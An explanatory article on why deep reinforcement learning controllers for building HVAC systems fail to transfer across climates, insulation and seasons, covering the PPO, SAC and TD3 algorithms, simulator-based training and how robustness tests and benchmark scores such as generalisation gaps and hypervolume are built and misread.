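# Why deep reinforcement learning controllers for buildings fail to generalise and forget what they learned

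## How a learned building controller is trained, and what can change around it

Heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) systems keep indoor air at temperatures that suit the people or machines inside. *Sinergym* (Campoy-Nieves, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2024) reports that buildings account for about 30% of global energy consumption, and that HVAC accounts for more than half of buildings' energy demand in developed countries. How much energy an HVAC system uses depends partly on how it is controlled, meaning when it heats or cools and by how much. Most buildings use thermostats and fixed rules for this.

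Reinforcement learning is another way to obtain a controller. A program tries actions, receives a numerical score after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the total score. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network determines the program's actions. Developers usually train that network in a simulation of one building under one climate. Weather, occupants and buildings all change afterwards, so a network that performed well in training may later control the building badly.

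### One office, every fifteen minutes

The standard test case is a small simulated office, which Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024) used in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*. The office has a single storey of about 464 square metres, with four zones along the outer walls and one in the middle (a zone is a part of a building that the control system treats as a unit). Every 15 simulated minutes, the controller receives 20 numbers. Six give the outdoor temperature and humidity, wind speed and direction, and two measures of sunshine. Others give the indoor temperature and humidity, the number of people present, estimates of their comfort, the current setpoints and the HVAC system's power draw. The last four give the year, month, day and hour. The 20 numbers include the air temperature of only one zone, although the office has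 five.

At each step, the controller outputs a heating setpoint between 15 and 22.5 °C and a cooling setpoint between 22.5 and 30 °C. The equipment heats when the indoor temperature is below the heating setpoint and cools when it is above the cooling setpoint. The simulation then advances 15 minutes. Each episode lasts one year, or 35,040 steps.

In reinforcement learning, the *state* is everything about the building that affects what happens next, including heat stored deep in the walls. The *observation* is the part of the state that the controller receives, here the 20 numbers. The *action* is the pair of setpoints, the *reward* is the score for the step, and the *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. The states, actions and rewards, together with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next and a distribution of starting states, make up a *Markov decision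 process*. When the policy receives only an observation, as in any real building, the process is *partially observable*.

The reward has to put energy and comfort on one scale. Manjavacas and colleagues used the default in their simulation software:

reward = −ω · λ_P · P − (1 − ω) · λ_C · D

P is the power demand of the HVAC system in watts. D is the number of degrees by which the indoor temperature lies outside the comfort range, and is zero inside it. The range was 23 to 26 °C from June to September and 20 to 23.5 °C for the rest of the year. The constants λ_P and λ_C bring watts and degrees to a comparable size, and the weight ω, normally 0.5, sets the balance between them. (In a more general formula earlier in the same paper ω weights comfort instead, so a reader who compares weights across papers should check which term the letter belongs to.)

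Suppose λ_P is 0.0001 and λ_C is 1. On a January afternoon the office is at 19 °C, one degree too cold, and the system draws 5,000 watts. The energy term is 0.25 and the comfort term is 0.5, so the reward is −0.75. At 20 °C and the same power, the reward would be −0.25. The episode's return is the sum of the rewards from all its steps. It is negative because every term is a penalty, and a better controller brings it closer to zero. Many building papers report the mean reward per step instead. A mean of −0.344 over a year corresponds to a return of about −12,000.

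The formula does not reward keeping a safety margin. A room at 20.1 °C in winter scores better than one at 21.5 °C if it takes less power. Campoy-Nieves and colleagues found that learned policies let temperatures drift towards the edge of the comfort range.

### PPO, SAC and TD3

The networks are small. For one of their algorithms, Manjavacas and colleagues used two hidden layers of 64 units, which gives the policy for this office fewer than 6,000 adjustable weights. Three training algorithms appear repeatedly in the literature on building control.

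*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which runs the current policy for a while, estimates which actions turned out better than expected, and makes those more probable. It trains on each batch of experience several times, and clips the updates to keep these repeated passes from changing the policy too much. Once an action's probability has moved by a set fraction, such as 20%, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

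PPO is an *on-policy* method, which means it learns from data the current policy has just produced and then discards them. In several of the settings Manjavacas and colleagues tried, a batch held 2,048 steps, or three weeks of building time. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) identify this need for new samples at each update as one reason deep reinforcement learning requires so much data.

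*Off-policy* methods train on random samples of past steps, which they keep in a replay buffer. Each step is stored as an observation, the action taken, the reward and the next observation. Manjavacas and colleagues tried several buffer sizes, including 10,000 and a million steps. With one step every 15 minutes, the larger buffer would hold 28 years of data. The smaller would hold about 104 days, so by autumn it would no longer contain any data from winter.

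Twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) is an off-policy method that trains a *critic* alongside the policy. The critic is a network that estimates the expected return from a given action. Its estimates contain errors, and training the policy to maximise them tends to favour actions whose return is overestimated. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, therefore trained two critics and used the lower estimate. They also updated the policy less often than the critics, to give the estimates time to settle.

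Soft actor-critic (SAC), developed by Haarnoja and colleagues, is also off-policy. It adds an entropy bonus to the reward, where entropy measures how random the policy's choices are. The bonus keeps the policy exploring, and when several actions look about equally good, the policy continues to try all of them.

All three methods multiply a reward by a discount factor for each step of delay, so near rewards count more than distant ones. With a factor of 0.99, a reward one day ahead counts for 38% of its value. In experiments by Manjavacas and colleagues, the best settings for TD3 included a factor of 0.9, at which a reward two and a half hours ahead counts for about a third of its value and one a day ahead for almost nothing. That horizon is short for a method that is supposed to outperform simple rules by planning ahead.

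The ranking of the three algorithms has not been consistent across studies. In a simulated data centre under New York weather, Manjavacas and colleagues found that TD3 earned the highest reward and PPO the lowest. Campoy-Nieves and colleagues used the same building model and weather file and found that PPO earned the highest. The second study trained for 40 simulated years instead of 20 and allowed a wider comfort range, and differences of that size seem to be enough to change the ranking.

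### Why training happens in a simulator

A controller that learns by trial and error makes mistakes, and in an occupied building those mistakes can leave people cold. Training is also slow. Manjavacas and colleagues used 20 simulated years of training, and in the 40-year runs of Campoy-Nieves and colleagues, the reward began to level off after about year seven. Some earlier studies reported reaching an acceptable policy in 20 to 50 days, but that is still weeks of poor control.

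Most researchers therefore train in a simulator, commonly EnergyPlus, a program that simulates a building's heat flows and equipment from a detailed description. EnergyPlus was made to run a whole period without stopping for instructions. Sinergym, which is open-source, pauses the simulation at each step, applies the policy's action, resumes, and returns the next observation and reward through Gymnasium, the standard interface between learning programs and simulated environments. The simulation uses one file for the building and another for the weather. The version that Campoy-Nieves and colleagues describe has four buildings, 13 weather files and 87 ready-made scenarios. *BuildingGym* (2025) presents a similar tool that lets users replace the simulation engine with a real building's management system.

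The weather file covers one typical year, so a policy that trains for 20 episodes trains on the same year 20 times. To vary the weather, Sinergym can add random noise that makes temperatures drift away from the recorded values and return to them. Manjavacas and colleagues used this noise to try to prevent the policy from fitting one exact sequence of days. The temperatures still vary around the values in the file, so adding noise to New York's weather, with an annual mean of 12.6 °C, does not produce a climate like Arizona's, with an annual mean of 21.7 °C.

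### Reactive baselines and model predictive control

A learned policy is worth using only if it improves on simpler controllers. The most common of these are reactive controllers, which respond to current readings using a formula or rule and do not learn. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller sets its output from the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. Rule-based controllers follow if-then instructions. For the five-zone office, Manjavacas and colleagues wrote one that uses one pair of setpoints from June to September and another for the rest of the year. These methods can also be combined. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes building control as a stack in which rules or a learned policy may choose the setpoints while PID loops underneath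 move the valves and fans.

In the office, the simple rule beat all three learning algorithms in all three climates. Under New York weather, its mean reward was −0.284, against −0.344 for SAC, the best of the three. In the data centre, TD3 beat the rule under the same weather, scoring −0.856 against −0.877. Manjavacas and colleagues attribute the difference to complexity, since a more sophisticated strategy has little to improve in a small office. A rule can also become unsuitable when conditions change; one that switches setpoints in June, for example, would be six months off in Sydney.

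Model predictive control (MPC) uses an explicit model of the building and forecasts of weather and occupancy to plan the best sequence of actions for the coming hours. It carries out the first action, takes new measurements and plans again. Manjavacas and colleagues credit it with better results than reactive control, but few buildings use it because the model must be carefully calibrated to each building's layout and thermal properties. Deep reinforcement learning needs no such model while it is running, though it has usually relied on one during training, in the simulator.

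### The heat balance and four kinds of change

A single equation is enough to sort the changes that a controller may meet. For a building treated as one zone:

C dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + Q

T is the indoor temperature and T_out is the outdoor temperature. R is the thermal resistance of the walls, windows and roof, and is high in a well-insulated building. C is the heat capacity, the energy it takes to warm the zone by one degree, and is high where there is a lot of concrete. Q is the heat that enters by other routes. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues split it into heat from the HVAC system (negative when it cools), heat from people and appliances, and heat from the sun. For several zones, *BEAVER* (Liu, Umenberger and Chen, 2025), a benchmark for building controllers, uses one such equation per zone and adds a term for the heat that passes between neighbouring zones.

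In an invented but plausible example, R is 0.005 °C per watt and C is 20 million joules per °C. With 21 °C inside and 0 °C outside, the zone loses 4,200 watts. If people and sunshine supply 1,200 watts, the HVAC system must supply the other 3,000. If the system is switched off, the temperature starts to fall by about half a degree an hour.

*Disturbances* are changes in the inputs that the controller cannot influence, chiefly the weather and the heat from occupants. If the outdoor temperature drops to −10 °C, the HVAC system has to supply 5,000 watts instead of 3,000, but the building still responds to heat in the same way.

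A change in *dynamics* alters that response. Halving R, by moving the policy to a badly insulated building, raises the heating needed on the same 0 °C day to 7,200 watts. Halving C instead leaves the steady demand at 3,000 watts, but the room now loses more than a degree an hour with the heating off, so timing that suited the heavy building no longer works. Equipment can also change the dynamics, since a worn heat pump or an undersized fan delivers less heat for the same setpoint.

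*Goals* are part of the reward, not the heat balance. They include the comfort range, the weight on energy and the electricity price. When they change, the best policy can change too, even though the physics stays the same. *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 6,000 simulated buildings, isolates this case with six tasks in the same building. The tasks combine two energy weights with three kinds of target temperature: constant, dependent on occupancy, and random.

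The last kind of change is in the number of *inputs and outputs*. In the work of Manjavacas and colleagues, the data centre has 29 observed variables and four setpoints, while the office has 20 and two. An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs, so a policy trained on the office cannot run in the data centre until someone alters it. In Building2Building, the number of controls ranges from two in a house to 36 in a medium-sized office.

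Real events often fall under more than one of these categories. A new tenant brings different computers, which is a disturbance, and may prefer a warmer room, which is a change of goal. Benchmarks also group changes differently. Liu and colleagues vary climate and wall insulation separately, whereas the "dynamics adaptation" tasks of Taboga and colleagues vary climate, building size and insulation together. Changing the weather file can also change the equipment. In the five-zone office, EnergyPlus auto-sizes the equipment, choosing its capacity to suit the hottest and coldest design conditions, and Sinergym updates those conditions to match the new location, according to its documentation page *Environments*. A policy moved from New York to Arizona may therefore face cooling equipment of a different capacity as well as different weather.

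### The contextual Markov decision process

The formal frame for such comparisons comes from Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. They had website visitors in mind, whose behaviour depends on age or location, which stay the same throughout a visit. Their model has a set of possible contexts, and each context c selects one Markov decision process:

M(c) = (S, A, p^c, r^c, π_0^c)

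Every context shares the same set of states S and set of actions A. The letter c marks the parts that may differ between contexts, which are the transition probabilities p, the reward r and the distribution of starting states π_0.

For buildings, Liu and colleagues define the context as thermal resistance R, thermal capacitance C and the climate. The current outdoor temperature is part of the state because it changes from step to step, while the climate, which determines how likely that temperature is, belongs to the context. Disturbances and dynamics enter through the transition function p, and goals through the reward r. Changes to the controller's inputs and outputs do not fit this formulation, because they alter the state space S and the action space A. To include such changes, Taboga and colleagues describe each building as a graph of zones and equipment, with a common vocabulary for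 the parts, and use the building's fixed attributes as the context.

A test of generalisation uses two sets of contexts, one for training and one for testing. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that much of the field has tested policies in exactly the environment they were trained in, which makes the two sets identical. Training in one office under one weather file gives a training set of one context. If the test contexts were absent from training and the policy gets no further training in them, the test measures zero-shot transfer. Whether the policy can observe the context is a separate choice. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark it cannot, and the 20 readings from the five-zone office also leave out insulation and heat capacity.

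In the standard definition, the environment draws the context at the start of an episode and keeps it fixed until the end, as *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. This suits insulation better than occupants, because an episode in building control usually lasts a year and a tenant might move into the office in July. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) uses a looser definition that covers such changes by allowing the context to switch partway through an episode. Sinergym's documentation uses "context" in a third way, for quantities such as occupancy that a user can reset at any moment from outside the control loop.

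## How robustness tests are built and read

A robustness test runs a trained policy in a setting different from its training setting and compares its score there with a reference score. The choice of reference matters because some settings are harder than others for any controller. An office in Arizona needs cooling for much of the year, so a good policy there may earn a lower reward than a poor policy in a mild climate.

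The generalisation gap allows for this by using a specialist as the reference, meaning a policy trained in the test setting itself. Write J(π, c) for the mean reward of policy π in context c, and π_c for the specialist trained in c. Then:

gap(π, c) = J(π_c, c) − J(π, c)

Both scores come from the same context, so both policies are tested with the same weather, walls and equipment, even where the simulator resizes the equipment to suit the climate. A positive gap means the transferred policy did worse than the specialist. The gap can also be negative, because training is not guaranteed to give the specialist the best possible policy.

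Much of the general literature uses the same name for a different quantity. Kirk and colleagues define the gap as a policy's average return in the training contexts minus its average return in the test contexts, by analogy with supervised learning. This works when both sets come from one distribution, because the test contexts are then about as hard as the training contexts, as in benchmark video games with randomly generated levels. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero, and that the size of the gap may mean little when rewards are not comparable between the two sets. They advise looking at test performance first and using the gap as a supplement. The lack of comparable rewards is a serious problem for buildings in different climates, as the results below show.

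### Three climates and nine scores

Manjavacas and colleagues trained a SAC policy for the five-zone office in each of three climates: cool (Washington State, with an annual mean of 9.3 °C), mixed (New York) and hot (Arizona). They ran each policy in all three climates. The table gives the mean reward per step, along with the scores of their seasonal rule and a controller that picks setpoints at random.

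| Controller | Run in cool | Run in mixed | Run in hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC trained in cool | −0.226 | −0.361 | −0.482 |
| SAC trained in mixed | −0.251 | −0.344 | −0.460 |
| SAC trained in hot | −0.258 | −0.366 | −0.454 |
| Seasonal rule | −0.198 | −0.284 | −0.416 |
| Random setpoints | −0.601 | −0.715 | −0.735 |

Each column holds the climate fixed, so the generalisation gap is the difference between scores in the same column. In the cool climate, the specialist scores −0.226 and the policy trained in the mixed climate scores −0.251, a gap of 0.025, or 11% of the specialist's score. The policy trained in the hot climate is 14% worse than the specialist. In the mixed climate, the policies trained in the cool and hot climates are 5% and 6% worse. In the hot climate, the policy trained in the cool climate is 6% worse and the one trained in the mixed climate is only 1% worse.

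The policy trained in Arizona does 14% worse in Washington than a policy trained there, but reading along its row makes it appear to improve by 43%, from −0.454 in Arizona to −0.258 in Washington. The train-minus-test gap is −0.196 for this move and +0.256 for the opposite move, from Washington to Arizona. Yet each transferred policy scores lower than the locally trained one by almost the same amount, 0.032 in Washington and 0.028 in Arizona.

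The rule and the random controller also score best in the cool climate and worst in the hot one, although neither learns. Most of the difference along a row therefore comes from the climate. Average power under the rule was 3,317 watts in the cool climate and 5,893 in the hot one. Manjavacas and colleagues warn that a reward of about −0.4 in hot weather could be comparable to one of about −0.2 in cool weather, since the system consumes less when heating than when cooling. One likely reason is that the office heats with gas, while their power measure covers only electricity.

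### One seed and twenty evaluation years

Training uses random initial network weights, random exploration and random draws from the replay buffer, all of which are fixed by a number called the *random seed*. Manjavacas and colleagues used the seed 42 throughout, so each SAC row in the table describes a single policy. A policy trained in the same climate with another seed would have scored somewhat differently, but the table doesn't show by how much.

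The study tested for statistical significance with the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the scores of two groups together and checks whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain. The differences within each test climate were significant (p < 0.05 in all cases). But the scores came from repeated evaluation years of the same few policies, and those years differ only through small random changes in the weather. Even the smallest gap in the table, 0.006 in the hot climate, is about five times the standard deviation between evaluation years, so the test was almost certain to find a difference. The result shows that this particular New York policy does worse in Arizona than this particular Arizona policy, but not that training in New York generally makes policies worse in Arizona.

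To support the wider claim, a study has to treat each trained policy as one data point, averaging its results over the evaluation years and then comparing groups of these averages. The smallest two-sided p-value a Mann-Whitney test can give is 0.10 with three policies in each group and about 0.03 with four, so a study that uses this test needs at least four seeds per climate to have any chance of a significant result.

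Differences between seeds can be large. Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026), in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, trained SAC to manage a chilled-water tank for an office in Brisbane, where electricity prices vary during the day. Compared with having no tank, the controller cut the weekly cost by 7.8% with one seed and 4.0% with the other. The best hand-written rule saved 6.3%, so whether SAC beat it depended on the seed. These savings are not on the same scale as the climate losses above, but variation of that size could easily hide a loss of 1% or 5%.

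The specialist comes first in all three climates, which would happen about once in 27 times if the rankings in each climate were independent and random. This evidence does not depend on the size of the nine scores. It seems reasonable to believe that training in the right climate helped, but to treat the individual percentages as rough.

### The rule that beat every policy

Even the specialists performed worse than the seasonal rule, by 14% in the cool climate, 21% in the mixed and 9% in the hot. In New York, replacing the rule with the specialist reduced performance by 0.060, while replacing the specialist with a policy from the wrong climate reduced it by only a further 0.017 or 0.022.

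A weak specialist also affects the generalisation gap, because the gap is measured against the specialist rather than the best achievable control. If better training had improved the specialists only in the conditions they were trained on, the gaps would have been larger. Manjavacas and colleagues describe the transfer losses as minor and generally acceptable, but they based that judgement on specialists that had not yet matched a simple rule.

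The comparison with the rule was not quite even. From June to September the rule heats to 26 °C and cools from 29 °C, but the learned policies could not set the heating above 22.5 °C. The summer comfort range starts at 23 °C, so on a cool summer night they could not turn on the heating until the room was already too cold. Manjavacas and colleagues noticed that SAC usually let the temperature fall below the comfort minimum in summer, and attributed this to difficulty adapting when the comfort range changes. The limit on the heating setpoint may explain part of the problem.

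A comparison is fairer when both controllers have the same information and the same permitted actions. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) describes a rule-based baseline that uses the same observations as the learned policies, works within the same action limits and aims for the same comfort band. Any difference in score then reflects how the controllers choose their actions.

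### BEAVER and the scoring of trade-offs

In their climate test, Manjavacas and colleagues gave energy and comfort equal weight in a single reward. The BEAVER benchmark, by Liu and colleagues, scores the two objectives separately. Its learning method produces a set of policies, some favouring comfort and others low cost, and each policy has two returns, one for each objective. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both returns and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto front*, which shows the available trade-offs.

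Comparing whole fronts requires reducing each to a number. *Hypervolume* is the size of the region that the front dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. For example, three invented policies might have comfort and cost returns of (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4), with the reference point at (0, 0). Each policy covers a rectangle from the origin to its point. The rectangles overlap and together cover an area of 11, which is the hypervolume.

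*Expected utility* is the weighted return of the best policy for each user, averaged over the preferences that users might have. A preference is a pair of weights that add up to one. A user who cares only about comfort does best with the policy (4, 1), which gives a weighted return of 4. A user who weights comfort and cost equally does best with (3, 3), which gives 3, and a user who cares only about cost does best with (1, 4), which gives 4. If these three users are equally common, the expected utility is about 3.67. Higher is better on both measures. Liu and colleagues also report *sparsity*, which is the sum of the squared distances between neighbouring points on the front, divided by the number of intervals. It is 5 in this example, and a lower value means that users have a finer choice of trade-offs.

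In the insulation test, Liu and colleagues varied the U-factor of the building's surfaces, which is the heat flow through a square metre per degree of temperature difference. A low U-factor means good insulation. They drew the value for each kind of surface independently, with outer walls ranging from about 0.27 to 2.19 W/m²·°C. They tested five combinations under two kinds of training, one with a single fixed set of U-factors and one with a new set in every episode. Each result is an average over five runs.

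| Insulation setting | Hypervolume (10⁷), fixed training | Hypervolume (10⁷), varied training | Expected utility (10³), fixed training | Expected utility (10³), varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.35 | 9.38 | 9.34 | 9.34 |
| 2 | 9.38 | 9.37 | 9.33 | 9.33 |
| 3 | 8.49 | 8.59 | 9.14 | 9.15 |
| 4 | 9.76 | 9.67 | 9.47 | 9.44 |
| 5 | 9.27 | 9.32 | 9.32 | 9.34 |

In the climate test, they trained only in a climate labelled Warm Marine and then ran the policies in five others.

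| Climate | Hypervolume (10⁷) | Change from Warm Marine | Expected utility (10³) | Change from Warm Marine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm Marine (training) | 10.13 | | 9.67 | |
| Hot Humid | 10.00 | −1% | 9.58 | −1% |
| Warm Dry | 9.59 | −5% | 9.25 | −4% |
| Mixed Marine | 8.78 | −13% | 8.80 | −9% |
| Cool Marine | 8.74 | −14% | 8.78 | −9% |
| Warm Humid | 8.59 | −15% | 8.71 | −10% |

Sparsity also rose in the Warm Humid climate, from 0.19 × 10⁵ to 7.24 × 10⁵, so the policies still on the front there had wide gaps between their trade-offs.

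These percentages are on a different scale from those of Manjavacas and colleagues. Hypervolume in two dimensions is an area, so if both returns fall by 5%, an area measured from zero falls by almost 10%. The reward formula, by contrast, makes changes in comfort look smaller. At each step, the comfort reward equals the number of zones minus 0.05 for each degree by which each zone misses its setpoint. With five zones, the reward is 4.75 if all are one degree off and 4.5 if all are two degrees off. Doubling the discomfort therefore lowers the reward by only about 5%, so a drop of a few per cent in BEAVER can correspond to a noticeable change in the rooms.

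### Drops without a specialist

Liu and colleagues conclude from the climate results that the policies have limited ability to generalise. That may well be true, but they trained no policies specifically for the five other climates, so the drops have two possible explanations. The policies may have controlled the building badly in Warm Humid weather, or that climate may be harder to manage, in which case a policy trained there would also have scored below 10.13.

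The nine office scores from Manjavacas and colleagues show how misleading it can be to compare a controller's score in a new climate with its score in the climate where it was trained. The controller trained in the cool climate scored −0.226 there, −0.361 in New York and −0.482 in Arizona, so its reward was 60% and 113% worse in the new climates. Measured against specialists trained in those climates, the transfer losses were only 5% and 6%. The comparison can also hide a loss. BEAVER's drop of 1% in the Hot Humid climate looks like successful transfer, but a specialist there might have scored well above 10.00.

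For insulation, some indirect evidence suggests that setting 3 is hard in itself. It has the lowest score under both kinds of training, and varied training raised its hypervolume by only 0.10, although it fell roughly 0.9 short of setting 1. If unfamiliar insulation had caused the shortfall, training on many kinds of insulation should have recovered more of it. This evidence is not conclusive, because a policy that has to control many buildings without observing their insulation may do worse in any one of them than a policy trained for that building alone.

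Comparing fixed and varied training within one setting is sound because the difficulty is the same for both. The comparison shows very little benefit from variety. In setting 3, the gain of 0.10 from varied training is about as large as the spread between runs, and in setting 4, varied training scored 0.09 lower than fixed training.

Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025) had already developed a score that corrects raw hypervolume for difficulty. Their paper, *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also developed the formal model that BEAVER uses. For each context, they take the Pareto front of the specialists trained there and rescale both objectives so that this front runs from 0 to 1. They then compute the hypervolume of the transferred policies on that scale and divide it by the specialists' hypervolume. A score of 1 means the two hypervolumes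 are equal. They define a similar ratio for expected utility.

In one of their examples, a simulated running robot, the raw hypervolume was 140,000 in the default environment, 93,000 on slippery ground and 57,000 in a hard environment. The corrected scores were 0.26, 0.14 and 0.10. Both measures rank the environments in the same order, but only the corrected scores show that the policies covered just a quarter or so of what specialists achieved even in the default environment. Liu and colleagues reported only raw values.

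Training specialist agents takes computing time, which may be why studies leave them out. Teoh and colleagues report that their evaluations, across eight algorithms and six kinds of task, took more than 1,700 days of computing in total. Small building models can take much less time. Zhao and colleagues trained two seeds side by side on a laptop in 9 to 25 minutes.

### Specialist, rule or optimum

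Scores from different settings need a common scale before anyone can average or compare them. The scale can use the score of the specialist, the reactive baseline or a near-perfect controller, and the choice can change which transfer looks worst. The next table applies three scales to the six transfers in the office. The third column divides the policy's reward by the seasonal rule's reward. Both are negative, so a lower ratio is better. The last column sets the random controller at 0 and the specialist at 1.

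| Trained in, run in | Loss against specialist | Ratio to rule | Random = 0, specialist = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, cool | 11% | 1.27 | 0.93 |
| Hot, cool | 14% | 1.30 | 0.91 |
| Cool, mixed | 5% | 1.27 | 0.95 |
| Hot, mixed | 6% | 1.29 | 0.94 |
| Cool, hot | 6% | 1.16 | 0.90 |
| Mixed, hot | 1% | 1.11 | 0.98 |

The policy that moved from the cool climate to the hot one has the second-best ratio to the rule but the worst position on the random-to-specialist scale. Percentage losses against the specialist depend on where the reward scale has its zero. A reward of zero would mean perfect comfort with no energy use, which no controller can reach. Rewards in the cool climate are closer to zero, so the same loss is a larger percentage there. Zhao and colleagues found that the part of the hourly cost that a controller could influence was typically 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the total.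 They therefore subtracted the cost of a reference controller under the same weather and load before calculating the reward.

Dividing a policy's score by that of a reactive baseline takes little computation, because the baseline is a rule that needs no training. Taboga and colleagues use this method in Building2Building. The ratio shows an owner whether the policy improves on ordinary control, but it also depends on how well the rule suits each setting. In the office, the specialist running in its own New York climate has a ratio of 1.21, worse than the 1.16 of the cool-climate policy in Arizona, because the rule happened to be strong in New York.

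A third option is to compare a controller with the best performance that is physically possible. Model predictive control (MPC) can come close to this in a simulation, because it can plan with the exact equations that drive the simulated building. Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy across many simulated zones and tested it on one zone with altered thermal properties. In that run, the policy cost 60.1% less than a controller with a constant setpoint and 46.6% more than MPC with the exact model. If the constant setpoint costs €100, the policy costs about €40 and MPC about €27, so the policy achieved roughly 83% of the possible saving.

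Boitel and Zhang also tested a building with three connected zones, where the policy cost only 14.5% more than MPC. They take the smaller difference as a sign that the policy copes well with complexity. However, MPC controlled each zone separately in that test, although heat passes between the zones. MPC may therefore have been further from the optimum, which would also make the difference smaller.

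Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting the margin between the best rule and a near-optimal controller. In the case with the water tank, a schedule with perfect knowledge of future load and weather saved 17.4%, against 6.3% for the best rule and 7.8% for the better SAC seed. SAC therefore obtained about 45% of the possible saving but only 13% of the margin above the best rule. In two other cases, which had no storage, the margins were only 1.3% and 0.18%, and SAC captured all of both. Zhao and colleagues did not test transfer, but the margin matters for transfer tests too. In a building where a good rule and the optimum differ by 0.2%, a learned policy has almost no advantage to lose, so the test can detect little except outright failure.

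### Held-out settings and worst cases

A test setting is *held out* if it played no part in producing the policy, either in training or in tuning. If developers choose learning rates, network sizes or when to stop training by looking at scores in the test setting, those scores will be too favourable. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by fixing ten two-week periods in advance. They made every tuning decision on five periods and kept the other five for the final results. Training episodes started on other days. All the periods came from one simulated house in Brussels and one year of weather, so the study tested new weeks rather than new settings, but the same division would work with climates or buildings.

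The test settings should also cover the range of conditions the policy is likely to meet. Kirk and colleagues warn that testing in a single context encourages methods that work only in that context. When possible, Teoh and colleagues chose test environments at the extremes of each parameter range, where failures are easier to find than near the middle.

Averages can hide such failures. Suppose a policy is used in 100 buildings and loses 2% in 95 of them and 60% in the other five. The median loss is 2% and the mean is 4.9%, and neither figure reveals the 60% losses. Taboga and colleagues, who trained 100 specialists for comparison, found a long tail of failed transfers like these. Teoh and colleagues summarise their results with the *interquartile mean*, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This prevents a few odd runs from deciding a comparison between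 algorithms, but it also removes the buildings an owner would worry about. A robustness test should report the spread across seeds and the spread across settings separately, along with the worst result.

Energy and comfort also need separate figures. In the cool climate, Manjavacas and colleagues' random controller used 25% less power than the rule but left the office outside the comfort range 63% of the time. In New York, SAC used 7% less power than the rule but left the office outside the range 33% of the time, compared with 28% for the rule. The combined reward shows only that SAC did worse. For the six transfers, Manjavacas and colleagues tabulated only the reward, so it is unclear whether the policies that changed climate wasted energy or left people uncomfortable.

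Time outside the comfort range is an incomplete measure because it ignores the size of each deviation. In the data centre under Arizona weather, TD3 was outside the range 15% of the time but never by more than 0.7 °C. Liebeskind and colleagues use kelvin-hours, which multiply the size of each deviation by its duration, so a room 2 °C too cold for three hours counts as six. They plotted energy use against kelvin-hours for twelve comfort weights and five seeds. MPC, SAC and a second learning algorithm all produced nearly the same curve. At the largest weight, the three differed by at most 2% in energy use, whereas treating the comfort limits as a strict requirement instead of a weighted penalty changed energy use by 7 to 33%. A transferred policy that uses 10% less energy than the specialist may therefore be at a colder point on the same curve and control the building no better.

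## When the weather, the season or the occupants change

The weather and the occupants can change while the building itself, with its insulation and heat capacity, stays exactly as it was.

### What a year of training weather contains

A policy may have to operate in an unusually mild or cold year, a season it was not trained on, a different climate, or a rare extreme such as a heatwave. How much these conditions differ from those in training depends on the weather file and on how much of the year the developers used.

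The typical-year weather files that Manjavacas and colleagues used combine months that were close to the long-term average, so they contain every season but leave out most extremes. The random noise added to them had little effect. When the New York policy ran in New York, the standard deviation of its reward between evaluation years was about 0.6% of the average. The reward would probably differ by more than that between a mild winter and a hard one.

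This kind of training covers every season of one climate, but little variation between years and almost no extreme weather. Training on only a few weeks or months leaves out even the next season.

### A new season

In *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues (2025) trained policies on the 14 days from 6 July and ran them as late as November. Their simulator replays outdoor temperatures recorded in 2023. Each policy acted every 15 minutes and trained for 15,000 steps, or about 11 passes through the same two weeks. They set out to compare SAC, TD3 and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the older method that TD3 improves on, but reported results only for SAC and DDPG.

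In that fortnight, SAC reached a return of −119.2 and DDPG −115.2, compared with −167.5 for the building's ordinary schedule. Goldfeder and colleagues then tested both methods on the fortnights starting on 6 August, 6 September, 6 October and 6 November. Both beat the schedule every time. SAC was slightly ahead in August and DDPG in the other three months. The returns of all three controllers fell towards November, which Goldfeder and colleagues attributed to the growing need for heating.

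Goldfeder and colleagues describe this as successful generalisation, but another of their experiments suggests that the schedule was easy to beat. They recorded the DDPG policy's actions in each test fortnight, averaged them over blocks of time, and replayed the averages as a fixed timetable. Blocks of up to eight hours reduced performance very little, and even a timetable with week-long blocks beat the ordinary schedule. A controller that holds one setting for a week cannot be responding to the weather from hour to hour, so the advantage in November may come mostly from avoiding the schedule's flaws. They did not train a separate policy on the November fortnight, which would have shown how much the July policy lost.

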